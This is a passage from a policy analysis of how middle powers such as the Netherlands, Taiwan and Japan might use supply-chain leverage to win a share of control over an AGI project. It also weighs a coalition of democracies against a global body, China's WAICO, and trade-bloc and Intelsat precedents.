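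The United States restricted its exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and pressed its allies to follow. The Dutch agreed in January 2023 and introduced controls that June, but gave ASML licences to keep shipping some machines. China's share of ASML's sales doubled that year, to 29%. In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to less advanced ASML machines. The Dutch revoked some of the licences in January 2024, after American complaints, and adopted the wider American limits that September.

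Some of this looks like Dutch influence, since the United States restricted its own companies first, which one official called a "down payment", and gave the Dutch time. But the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and several former American officials told Dylan that they should have moved faster. None of them said they waited for fear of Dutch retaliation; they held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances. Former officials might be reluctant to admit that a small ally had worried them, but their account fits what the Dutch eventually did.

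ASML would find it very hard to operate without the United States. Its subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for its EUV machines, and ASML builds the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. If the Dutch stopped deliveries, the United States could stop supplying parts. The Dutch would also have to cut off Taiwan, where the machines that print most American AI chips are located. Those machines would keep working for a while. ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year, so withholding new ones would mainly slow the growth of chip production, probably over a year or more. Withdrawing the engineers who maintain the existing machines would affect production sooner.

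Dylan concludes that a middle power has leverage only if three conditions hold: the leading power cannot easily replace what the middle power controls, the leading power would lose more from a cut-off than the middle power would, and the middle power can withstand retaliation for long enough. The first is the only one the Netherlands clearly meets. China comes much closer to meeting all three with rare earths, metals that many electronic and military products need. *Pax Silica* (Byrappa, Buzna and Kovats, 2026) describes how China turned its dominance into leverage with export controls in April and October 2025. In a truce that November, China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

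A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would make allies match American controls on chipmaking equipment or face US restrictions. It would also stop the Dutch company ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. The Dutch trade minister responded that his country "will not be dictated to" (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year.

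The Dutch response has been mild compared with stopping deliveries. The government is working with Germany, France and the European Commission against the MATCH Act. If it passes, they will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider EU countermeasures, according to Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced an appeal to Congress in early December, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). If the Dutch are this cautious about defending their own company's sales, they seem unlikely to withhold machines to get a vote in an AGI project.

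Others are more optimistic about such positions. Chatham House recommends that middle powers specialise in one part of the AI supply chain to gain leverage, and gives ASML as an example. Bennett School (2026), part of Cambridge University, thinks that countries' positions in the chain can give them far more leverage than their diplomatic weight suggests. That may be true of some countries, but the best-documented negotiation so far is evidence against it.

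### Taiwan's factories

An export cut-off by Taiwan would hurt the United States more than one by any other country. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. It now makes some in Arizona, but nearly all final packaging of advanced AI chips still happens in Taiwan. If shipments stopped, American data centres would run out of new deliveries within weeks, although the chips they already have would keep running.

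The loss would grow quickly because AI compute is growing quickly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that received no new chips for a year would have about 30% of the compute it would otherwise have had. With growth of 2.5-fold a year, it would have 40%. China would need about 20 months to catch up with the United States even if American compute stood still and China's kept growing 3.3-fold a year. A halt in Taiwan would also cut off many of the chips that China now gets.

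Taiwan would find it almost impossible to make this threat. Chatterjee (2026), in *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?*, reports that data-processing machines made up a third of Taiwan's $574 billion of exports in the first eight months of 2026. More importantly, Taiwan relies on American weapons and the possibility of American help to deter a Chinese invasion. The United States could retaliate by delaying arms deliveries, and China would notice. So although Taiwan has the most bargaining power, it may be the country least free to use it. MacAskill's plan also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, so the other democracies could not count on its factories in negotiations.

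### Memory and materials

South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If South Korea cut off supplies, chip production would be disrupted once chip companies had used up their stocks, probably within a few months. This would hurt the United States less than a Taiwanese cut-off, because the American company Micron also makes this memory. South Korea would lose sales of its most important export, and the United States could respond by imposing tariffs, refusing to supply it with AI chips, or threatening to withdraw some of the troops that help defend it against North Korea.

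Japan supplies chemicals, wafers and production equipment, and it has tried a restriction of this kind, though against South Korea. In July 2019 it tightened export controls on three materials that Korean chipmakers needed. The chipmakers kept their factories running, found other suppliers and invested in domestic production. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. Some materials would be harder to replace, but the episode suggests that a short interruption gives the buyer a reason to stop depending on the supplier.

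Japan's reliance on American chips also limits what it can threaten. Noetra, its national effort to build AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. If Japan restricted exports of materials, the United States could refuse to license those chips for export.

### Researchers, markets and electricity

Losing many foreign researchers at once would immediately slow work at American AI companies. But a democracy would struggle to stop its citizens from working in California. The United States could offer them residence and eventually citizenship, and their home country might lose them for good. The threat of withdrawing researchers also gets weaker as AI does more of the research.

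Other countries could more easily close their markets to American AI. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, according to Brookings, and could favour non-American AI in new contracts. American companies would lose revenue over months and years, while European hospitals and factories might have to use worse models. The United States would probably retaliate with tariffs. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

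Countries that host American data centres could cut off their electricity within a day. That would seriously harm a company with a training run there, but foreign investors would be slow to return, and the host would still need American licences for new chips. The United States has more than ten times as many data centres as any other country. Countries with spare electricity would have more influence if American companies ran short of it at home. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) think that AI infrastructure is important enough to shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead.

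### MacAskill's inducements and threats

MacAskill accepts many of the threats on his list are far outside what governments would consider today. He expects this to change if leaders come to believe AGI is close, because they would then fear total disempowerment. The table sorts his proposals by whether governments could use them now.

| Inducement or threat | Could governments use it now? | If leaders expected AGI soon |
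|---|---|---|
| Share the cost | Yes, but the partners' money is small beside American companies' | Matters less, because the United States would pay almost anything |
| Guarantee chip supplies and expand factories | Yes | Matters more, if the extra chips arrive in time |
| Provide foreign researchers and reassure reluctant American ones | Partly | Matters more until AI does most of the research |
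| Offer checks on the US government's power | Yes, but it has little appeal | Could persuade Americans who fear their own government |
| Close markets to American AI | Yes, at the risk of tariffs | More credible, but lost sales would matter less to Washington |
| Buy chips and reserve them for a shared project | On a small scale, with American licences | The United States would probably refuse the licences |
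| Withhold chips, machines or materials | Hardly | Credible |
| Supply China instead | Hardly | Credible only from a country that feared American control more than Chinese power |
| Stop citizens from working on American AI | Hardly | More credible, but still hard to enforce |
| Build a rival project and threaten to race or sell its weights to China | No, because it would take years | Credible only if AGI were still many years away |
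| Cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war | No | More credible from rivals than from allies |

Inducements are the most useful bargaining tools available now. MacAskill suggests that partners could put the project first in line for new chips and persuade ASML and TSMC to expand, with the project's demand making up for any customers they lost. That would address a shortage without requiring anyone to threaten an ally. Money is less persuasive. MacAskill expects founders to invest in proportion to their equity, so the eight partners would pay about $150 billion towards a $1 trillion project. This is about 13 times the public money behind the EU's tender, but far less than five American companies are spending this year.

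Threats to supply China might hurt the United States more than the current state of Chinese chipmaking suggests. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that, without foreign memory, Huawei could produce only about 1% as much AI compute as Nvidia by 2028. Korean memory could therefore help China a lot, but American rules already restrict such sales, and South Korea has its own reasons to worry about a stronger China. Lithography may also come to provide less leverage. ORF Middle East's *ASML bottleneck* cites a Reuters report that China had built a prototype EUV machine by December 2025, though it was not yet commercially viable.

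Airbus is an encouraging precedent for MacAskill's rival project. European countries set it up partly to prevent an American monopoly in airliners, and it now has most of the market, but it took more than 30 years to deliver more aircraft than Boeing in a year. A threat to repeat this with AGI would matter only if leaders took AGI seriously and thought they had plenty of time.

Forethought also includes MacAskill's reply to doubts about credibility, which is that the United States would keep control of most decisions in his plan, so its partners would be asking for little and their threats might not need to be very credible. He says the same was true of Intelsat. This is reasonable, but weak threats can win only small concessions, and the six-of-nine rule and the kill switches would be larger ones because they would restrain the United States.

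He thinks American leaders probably won't expect an intelligence explosion, at least until late. In that case, other countries couldn't use most of the strongest threats he describes. He suggests that advocates make leaders more aware of the possibility, which would also make an international project more likely. But an American president convinced that AGI would decide everything might be less willing to share it, and would retaliate harder against anyone who tried to slow it down.

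### Should other democracies unite first?

MacAskill proposes that the other democracies form a bloc before they approach Washington. Making an advanced AI chip takes Dutch machines, German mirrors, Japanese materials and Korean memory, so any one of these countries could in principle stop production alone. The main advantage of a bloc is that it could withstand American retaliation. If the United States put tariffs on Dutch goods, the other members could respond together, and their companies could agree not to take the business ASML lost. Japan's Nikon, for example, is ASML's only competitor in the older machines that the two governments argued over.

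Each member would still have a reason to leave. If the bloc won votes for all eight countries, South Korea would benefit even if it had avoided the fight. The United States could offer it lower tariffs and early access to new models in return for settling first. The others would then have less to bargain with and more reason to settle too. Members could make the bloc harder to split by agreeing in advance to share the cost of retaliation, but countries that expected to pay into this arrangement would have to trust those that expected to receive the money.

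American officials may try to keep such a bloc from forming. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, that would bar signatories of Pax Silica, the US-led group for AI supply chains, from also belonging to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter's immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation, but it does not name China, so the wording could also cover a bloc of democracies. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. Japan, South Korea and the EU had signed the Pax Silica declaration by then.

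EU members are also divided. France at first opposed EU participation in Pax Silica, and member states compete over where to put computing centres and whose companies should lead. A large new EU budget would need every member's agreement, whereas a qualified majority can approve trade retaliation under the EU's anti-coercion law. Japan and South Korea also distrust each other over technology, and Japan's 2019 export restrictions on South Korea probably made this worse.

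Quincy Institute's *Workarounding while the international order fractures* finds that technology cooperation among middle powers has increased sharply over the past five years. Brookings recommends building on this through joint purchasing and shared AI projects for factories, hospitals and electricity grids. But it advises against using supplies to apply pressure, and it aims to keep countries from depending wholly on the United States or China. Noetra does not expect its main robotics model until about 2030. A bloc like this would be much easier to form than the one MacAskill wants, but it would come too late for a negotiation over AGI in the next few years, and it might never ask for a vote.

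### An illustrative calculation

The following invented numbers show how an American negotiator might compare the options. Suppose the United States values each option by multiplying the chance that its project builds AGI first by the share of control it keeps.

| Option | Chance of leading | American share of control | Value to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go alone | 60% | 100% | 0.60 |
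| Coalition of democracies | 80% | 80% | 0.64 |
| Global body | 90% | 25% | about 0.23 |

The United States narrowly prefers the coalition. It would refuse to join if it thought its chance of leading alone was above 64%, or if either the coalition's chance of leading or the American share of control fell below 75%. If American officials put their chance alone at 68%, partners could win their agreement only by raising the coalition's chance of leading above 85%, leaving the United States more than 85% of control, or pushing its chance alone back below 64%. Extra chips could raise the coalition's chance enough, and a believable threat to withhold chips could sufficiently lower the United States' chance alone.

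By the same method, the smallest share of control the United States would accept in the coalition is its chance when acting alone divided by the coalition's chance. With the original figures, that is 0.60 ÷ 0.80, or 75%. If partners could credibly threaten to use their supply-chain leverage to reduce its chance alone to 50%, the minimum would fall by 12.5 percentage points, to 62.5%.

Even if the global body were certain to build AGI first, it would be worth only 0.25 to the United States, too little to make it acceptable. The United States would accept it only if the American share of control rose above two thirds, or if the country's chance of building AGI first on its own fell below 22.5%. If the coalition were also an option, the American share would have to exceed 71%. A body that gave one country that much control would no longer be the global democracy its supporters want.

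The refusal looks much less firm if the United States also fears a catastrophe. If it considered losing control of AI ten times as bad as full control of AGI is good, it would prefer the global body to going alone as long as the body reduced the chance of that catastrophe by at least 3.75 percentage points. If it considered the catastrophe only as bad as full control is good, the reduction would have to be at least 37.5 points. Changing how Americans see the danger could therefore affect the country's decision more than anything the Netherlands or South Korea can withhold.

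The example also assigns no value to a future in which somebody else leads, although Americans would presumably prefer British leadership to Chinese leadership. It treats the United States as a single negotiator, but a president, Congress and the AI companies could each judge the options differently.

The model's least realistic assumption is that countries can divide control in any proportion, as they can with money. The United States would decide some matters alone and might have only a veto over others. If it could also seize the data centres once they contained AGI, its real share in the coalition might be close to 100%, and the coalition would be worth nearly 0.80 to it. A president who saw this would be eager to sign, and the partners would have paid for a project they had almost no control over.

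## Does pressing for a global body make a coalition less likely?

America's partners might win some control over an AGI project, but probably not much, and a global body would require far more. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, MacAskill and Hadshar argue that global democratic governance is unlikely to be feasible because the United States would have to give up a lot of power, and that pushing hard for it "may make a multilateral project of any kind less likely". The US government would then be more likely to develop AGI alone, and the world could end up with "something like autocracy".

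MacAskill and Hadshar make this claim cautiously. It concerns pushing hard for a global democracy, not merely preferring one, and they describe all their recommendations as weakly held. They present it as the least controversial of their arguments for a coalition but offer no evidence for it. The claim also depends on what would happen if the campaign failed. If American companies went on building AI under regulation, the result might be much less like autocracy than a project run by the US government.

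### How a global campaign could do damage

Few officials understand both treaties and frontier AI, and a summit usually produces one main text. If Britain spent its G20 presidency on a framework for all countries, its diplomats would have less time to help Japan and the Netherlands agree on a joint position towards Washington. This loss is probably small for governments, because ambassadors handle the UN, while defence and trade ministries would negotiate much of any coalition. It may matter more for the research groups that write the designs, because a group of five people cannot draft two treaties well.

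The United States might also walk out of talks on a global body, but that would not necessarily stop it from working with allies on its own terms. Four months after it voted against the UN panel's membership, it expanded Pax Silica, its group for AI supply chains, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

A walk-out from talks on a global body threatens a coalition mainly if the partners make one a condition of the other. Suppose Germany and Canada refused to join any project in which India had no vote. In the invented bargaining figures used earlier, the United States valued a coalition at 0.64, going alone at 0.60 and a global body at 0.23. If its partners offered only the global body, it would go alone, and both sides would lose a coalition they preferred to that outcome. The United States also preferred a coalition to going alone by only 0.04, so a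 little ill feeling could erase that preference.

Pressing for a global body could also turn politicians against a coalition. A senator who hears about giving 193 governments a vote might come to oppose every kind of shared control. Something like this may have happened in 1919, when President Wilson came home from Paris with a commitment to join the League of Nations and a separate treaty promising to defend France against Germany. Henry Cabot Lodge, who led the Senate's fight over the League, was friendlier to the French treaty. But the Senate spent months on the League, rejected it, and never voted on the treaty with France. Britain's matching promise depended on the American one, so it lapsed too. The French treaty might have failed anyway, since many senators disliked any permanent commitment in Europe.

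### How it could help instead

A project that gives the United States 52% of the votes looks like a modest request next to a global body in which foreign governments could outvote it. Robert Cialdini and colleagues found a similar effect in 1975, when they asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Of the students asked only for this, 17% agreed. Half agreed in a group that was first asked for two hours a week over two years, which everyone refused. But the effect disappeared in a second experiment when a different person made the smaller request. If that carries over to diplomacy, campaigners for a global body at the UN would do little for a coalition that other people were proposing. The same governments would have to ask for the global body and then visibly settle for the coalition.

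In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg studied something closer to the political case, in two online experiments on the animal rights and climate movements. A radical group made people more willing to support a moderate group in the same movement if the radical group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not if only its aims were radical. A polite campaign for a world parliament has radical aims but doesn't use radical tactics. Recognising an inflated opening demand is also part of American negotiators' job, so the contrast with a global body probably helps a coalition less than the coalition's supporters might hope.

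Trade history offers a better precedent. In 1948, 53 countries signed a charter for an International Trade Organization in which each member would have one vote. Congress never approved it, and President Truman gave up in 1950. But 23 countries had negotiated a smaller deal, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which survived and became the basis of the World Trade Organization.

The difference from 1919 may lie in who had to approve the smaller deal. The French treaty needed approval from the same Senate that was fighting over the League, whereas Truman could apply the GATT under powers he already had. MacAskill's plan would probably need Congress to fund it and the Senate to approve its treaty, so a fight there over a global body could seriously harm it. Amodei's looser coalition could start without a treaty, so it is much less exposed to such a fight.

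Universal talks can also produce things a coalition needs. Chatham House warns that the UN risks negotiating on AI down to the lowest common denominator, but thinks such talks can still signal willingness for dialogue and make further cooperation possible. For example, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, relies on inspectors from the IAEA, a nearly universal body. Since 1992, the group has generally required buyers without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear activities.

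MacAskill's project could likewise inspect outsiders with a method that India and Brazil had helped design. American officials might reject a method because it came from the UN, although they have relied on the IAEA for decades. The larger difficulty is time, because a coalition that had to start within two years could not wait for 193 governments to agree on how to inspect a data centre.

### How much damage would be acceptable?

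Nobody appears to have measured any of these effects on AI policy, but we can still work out how much damage a campaign for a global body would have to do before it stopped being worthwhile.

Call the value of a global body *G* and the value of a coalition *C*, and set the value of the United States acting alone at zero. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a global body by *q* and lowers the chance of a coalition by *d*. The campaign gains *qG* and loses *dC*, so it is worth it if

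*d* < *q* × (*G* ÷ *C*).

Suppose the campaign for a global body has a 2% chance of success. If a coalition is 90% as valuable as a global body, the campaign is worthwhile only if it lowers the coalition's chance of forming by less than about 2.2 percentage points. If a coalition is half as valuable, the limit is 4 points. Both limits are low, so someone who thinks a coalition is nearly as good as a global body should be unwilling to reduce its chance by much for such a small chance of a global body.

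The fall in the coalition's chances has to include cases where the global body replaces a coalition that would otherwise have existed. If every success replaced a coalition, those cases would account for 2 of the 2.2 points, leaving only about 0.2 for coalitions lost to a walk-out or guilt by association. If the successes came instead in cases where the United States would have acted alone, all 2.2 points would remain for such losses. If a coalition were worth half as much, at least 2 points would remain in either case.

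The result also depends on how likely the coalition was to begin with. If it had a 20% chance, a campaign would have to reduce that chance by more than a ninth to fail the test at 0.9. If it had a 5% chance, the campaign would have to reduce it by nearly half. If the chance was below 2.2%, even eliminating it would not make the campaign fail. The objection is therefore strongest for people who think a coalition is fairly likely, which is hard to believe when the plan gives other countries kill switches over American data centres.

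The same test works for a single campaigner, whose effect on either chance would be tiny, because only the ratio between the two effects matters. But nobody could detect a fall of two percentage points in the chance of something that happens at most once, so people who agree on the arithmetic can still disagree about the campaign. If an ambitious demand makes a coalition more likely, *d* is negative and the campaign is worth it even if it has no chance of reaching its stated goal.

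Both values are measured relative to the United States acting alone, so someone who rates all three outcomes on another scale must subtract the value of acting alone from the other two before taking the ratio. The table shows the results for a scale where human extinction is 0 and a global body is 1, again assuming a 2% chance of success.

| Value of the US acting alone | Acceptable fall if a coalition is worth 0.9 | Acceptable fall if a coalition is worth 0.5 |
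|---|---|---|
| −1 (a tyranny worse than extinction) | 2.1 points | 2.7 points |
| 0 | 2.2 points | 4 points |
| 0.4 | 2.4 points | 12 points |
| 0.6 | 2.7 points | Any fall |

The worse it would be for the United States to act alone, the closer the acceptable fall gets to 2 points, because preventing that then matters far more than choosing between a global body and a coalition. MacAskill and Hadshar fear autocracy, so they belong near the top of the table. Someone who trusts American institutions and thinks a coalition would be only slightly better can accept a much larger fall.

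In the last cell, a coalition is worse than the United States acting alone, so making a coalition less likely is a benefit. A campaign for a global body would then be worthwhile even if it could never succeed. This view is unusual but not unreasonable. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that outsiders would find a coalition harder to check than a single country, and someone might conclude that the world would be safer if several powerful democracies stayed outside the project and could resist it. Anyone who thinks a global body would be worse than American control should oppose the campaign, unless it happens to make a coalition more likely.

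### Could a coalition make a global body less likely?

The same calculation applies to pressing for a coalition, which could make a global body less likely. If a coalition is worth 0.9 times as much as a global body, raising the coalition's chance by 2 percentage points makes up for lowering the global body's chance by as much as 1.8 points. If a coalition is worth half as much, the limit is 1 point. Few people think a global body is likely, so a coalition campaign may not be able to lower its chance by much. But the campaign could also make an agreement between the United States and China less likely, which would be a greater loss for safety.

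A coalition could do this damage by dividing countries into blocs, prompting China to set up a rival organisation, or giving its own members privileges they would rather not share. China has set up an organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, when he warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and the total soon reached 38. China's legislature ratified the agreement in November, Mchunu reports in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation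 Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026).

### What WAICO can do

On paper, WAICO is much like a global body that gives each state one vote. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that any state may apply to join and that the agreement takes effect after three ratifications. Its council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two thirds of all members must be present. With 38 members, the smallest valid meeting would have 26, and 18 of them could carry a decision, so China could in principle be outvoted in its own organisation.

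But it could not lose much. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include training officials, matching countries that want AI with suppliers, coordinating technical standards and encouraging open-source software. None of these would let members stop a training run in China or anywhere else. Members pay according to a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, and the council may accept money from companies and individuals.

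SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists WAICO's first 37 countries. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa as well as Russia and Belarus, but not India. A Chinese estimate says they have nearly half the world's population, though UN projections suggest about 40%. Even at the lower figure, they have about four times as many people as the nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan.

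Plans for a coalition probably did not prompt all this, because they came later. Li proposed WAICO five months before the United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. MacAskill's plan and Amodei's June essay came later still. American chip controls did come first, in October 2022, and Chinese writers connect the two. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports that a Chinese research institute contrasted an open path through WAICO with an American path of export controls and exclusive blocs. Denying China chips may therefore have contributed, and both coalition plans would continue to deny them.

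The United States also gave China an opportunity by pulling back. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) notes that the Trump administration cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy work and withdrew from bodies such as the Freedom Online Coalition, while China trained officials in developing countries and won support at the UN. If American absence explains WAICO better than exclusion does, a coalition that offered poorer countries something useful might weaken WAICO's appeal. Basu wrote in May that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions, but more than two dozen signed up to one two months later.

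Experts disagree about how much of a rival WAICO is. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 sees it as a parallel institution that will make China's state-controlled approach seem normal. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks it mostly brings together aid and training that China already provided country by country. Blablová's description better fits what WAICO has done so far, though an organisation can take on new functions once it has staff and a building.

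WAICO could affect a global body most directly through votes at the UN. Basu expects China to use WAICO to agree on positions that members then take to the UN together. If all 38 members voted together in the General Assembly, they would need 27 more states to block a decision that required two thirds. But they have not acted as a bloc so far. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa had already joined WAICO when their leaders signed the September call for an international institution on frontier AI, and China did not sign that call.

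António Guterres attended the Shanghai meeting and called WAICO a "natural development" of a Chinese initiative from 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, proposed turning the Chinese idea into a treaty body that could monitor compliance with safety standards. A global body could in principle grow out of WAICO, but the United States is very unlikely to join an organisation headquartered in Shanghai, and without the United States the body could not govern most frontier AI.

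### Making countries choose

The American response could divide countries more than WAICO itself has. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the State Department addressed its draft letter against joining competing initiatives to 35 countries. These countries had signed a separate American statement on AI in June. The letter includes the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." An American official told Reuters that the letter was meant to make clear that countries could not join both American and competing initiatives.

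For now the letter would force very few countries to leave either group. In October Kazakhstan was still the only country in both the American and Chinese groups, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia chips, and the first was late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. China supplies other parts of its technology, and the Kazakh government also wants a say in the rules. If Kazakhstan had to choose, it would probably lose either its best source of chips or a seat in an organisation run by its largest neighbours.

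Kazakhstan's case matters mainly for its effect on countries that have not yet joined either group. If Kazakhstan lost its chips, a government in Peru or Ghana might stay out of WAICO, but it might also decide that joining any AI organisation was a declaration of loyalty and stay out of a global one too. Neither MacAskill nor Amodei proposes such an ultimatum. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, Kazakhstan could belong to WAICO and still be in good standing.

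### What happened with trade blocs

Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1990s, when Jagdish Bhagwati asked whether regional trade blocs were building blocks or stumbling blocks for global free trade. Members of a bloc charge one another low *preferential* tariffs and charge everyone else a higher *general* tariff. We would expect members to go on to cut their general tariffs if blocs help global trade, and to keep them high if blocs get in the way.

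In *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization*, Nuno Limão used detailed American data and found that the United States made smaller general tariff cuts on goods it already imported at preferential rates from some partners. One explanation is that a preference is valuable only while others lack it. If the United States lets in Mexican shirts duty-free in return for help with migration or drugs, cutting the tariff on everyone's shirts makes the favour to Mexico worth less.

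Researchers writing for VoxEU found the opposite in Latin America. They compared industries in which countries had given their neighbours large preferences with those in which the preferences were small, and found no clear evidence that preferences led to higher tariffs on outsiders. They concluded that regional deals were a building block. Another VoxEU article gives the reasoning. Suppose Argentina lets in Brazilian cars free of duty but taxes Japanese ones. Argentines may then buy more expensive Brazilian cars, and the government loses the revenue it would have collected on Japanese cars. Argentine carmakers already have to compete with Brazil, so a tariff on Japanese cars protects them less than before. The tariff therefore does more harm and has less political support. The article adds that American and European tariffs were already very low, which left them little room to change in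 either direction.

Broader studies mostly support the Latin American result. In *Are Trade Blocs Building or Stumbling Blocks?*, Baldwin and Seghezza used over a million observations from 23 large trading nations. Where countries had high general tariffs, they tended to give small preferences or none, so their general and preferential tariffs were high or low together. This is evidence against the idea that blocs replace global liberalisation, but it does not show that blocs cause liberalisation, because a powerful industry could keep both tariffs high.

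*Preferential Trade Agreements and MFN Tariffs* (Kuenzel and Sharma, 2020) tries to measure whether preferential tariff cuts cause countries to lower their general tariffs. It uses worldwide data from 2001 to 2010 and instrumental variables, a statistical method that relies on changes in preferential tariffs that do not result from a country's decisions about its general ones. For each percentage point that a country cut its tariffs under preferential agreements, it cut its general tariffs by 0.42 points. The effect came from countries whose agreements covered more areas of policy.

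These studies suggest that a small group usually does not prevent wider cooperation and may encourage it, but they are much less reassuring about AI. A bloc's members cut tariffs on outsiders because high tariffs cost them money, and an AGI project has no obvious equivalent. Limão's explanation applies more easily to AI, because MacAskill's founders would also hold privileges that lose value when shared. Each new member with a vote would make the founders' own votes worth less. South Korea, for example, might not want India to have a veto even if it welcomed Indian customers.

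The trade blocs also formed under an existing global organisation. Binding commitments at the World Trade Organization prevented the United States and the EU from raising many of their tariffs on outsiders. AI has no such organisation. Tariffs can also come down gradually over decades, whereas the members of an AGI project might have only one chance to admit others before the project became too powerful to bargain with.

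These studies also measure what blocs do once they exist, but do not test whether campaigning for global free trade stops countries from forming blocs, which is the question MacAskill and Hadshar's claim raises. Some commentators on trade make the scarce-attention argument in reverse, blaming the spread of regional deals for the stalled talks at the World Trade Organization. Freund and Ornelas (2009), in *Regional Trade Agreements*, reviewed the research and concluded that blocs had not stopped their members from opening up to outsiders, but that nobody had properly tested whether blocs undermined the global system.

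### When institutions overlap

A coalition, WAICO and a UN body could all exist at once. Political scientists call a set of overlapping institutions, none in charge of the others, a *regime complex*. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects AI to end up with one and sees some advantages in it. Countries can use a universal body where everyone's participation matters and a small group where speed or shared values matter more, and they can make progress without waiting for a treaty. But the institutions may contradict one another, and a country that dislikes one can turn to another (forum shopping) or set up a competitor. The paper treats climate change as an example of overlapping institutions working together and cyberspace as a warning of how badly great-power rivalry can split them.

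Turbov (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *Beyond the AI arms race* that different forums are already aligning on how to apply AI to shared problems without demanding identical rules. That is encouraging for projects in medicine or farming, but it is weaker evidence about control of AGI, where the great powers would be arguing over which of them could stop the others.

Neither work measures how often overlapping institutions help or hurt, but WAICO has a close precedent. China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2013, while the US Congress was holding up a reform that would give China and other emerging economies more votes in the International Monetary Fund. The United States discouraged its allies from joining the bank. Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join anyway, and Germany, France and Italy followed within days. The bank opened with 57 founding members.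 Congress approved the IMF reform in December 2015. Older development banks co-financed three of the new bank's first four loans.

In that case, giving China too few votes in one institution helped create a rival, and American pressure on countries to choose between the two failed. But the rival was fairly harmless, and may even have helped bring about reform of the older institution. This suggests that sending the letter is riskier for the United States than Kazakhstan's membership in both bodies.

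It would be risky to expect the same from institutions that limit AI development. Overlap does little harm when institutions lend money for roads, train officials or share medical tools. But if a coalition and WAICO each licensed their own members' training runs, a company that failed one body's safety test could move its work to a country in the other. Each body would then have a reason to relax its rules to keep companies from leaving. To avoid this, the United States and China would need to accept the same limit on training runs, whichever organisations they belonged to.

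## Could a coalition later become global, or can the choice be avoided?

If coalitions reliably grew into global bodies, nobody would have to choose between the two. A few democracies could start quickly, and everyone else could get a vote later. William MacAskill's plan for an AGI project relies partly on this hope, since its treaty is temporary. The plan is modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, which the United States dominated at first and which later opened up.

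### How Intelsat opened up

In August 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to build a worldwide satellite network together with other countries. Within a month, as Forethought recounts, the US government had decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations. It expected them to want one vote per country, and it feared that the Soviet Union would stall. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised that they lacked the technology, and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get. In August 1964 they signed interim agreements with the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia.

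Members invested and voted in proportion to their expected use, measured by international telephone traffic. The United States got about 61% of the votes. (Forethought gives 60.1%, probably by mistake. Newcomers could take up to 17% of the votes from the founders, which would have cut a 60.1% share to 49.9%, but Forethought also reports that the United States was guaranteed at least 50.5%.) Important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points on top of the United States' share. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 between them, so the United States had to win over at least one European country. If members had not agreed on a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points, and the United States could go ahead with just those three. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

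In return for this control, the United States promised to renegotiate. The interim agreements required it to call a conference, and they established in advance that any member of the International Telecommunication Union could join and that every party would have a part in setting policy. The agreements set a target of January 1970 for new terms. Talks began in February 1969, but the new terms didn't take effect until February 1973. The old terms applied until then, so the United States kept its majority for three extra years.

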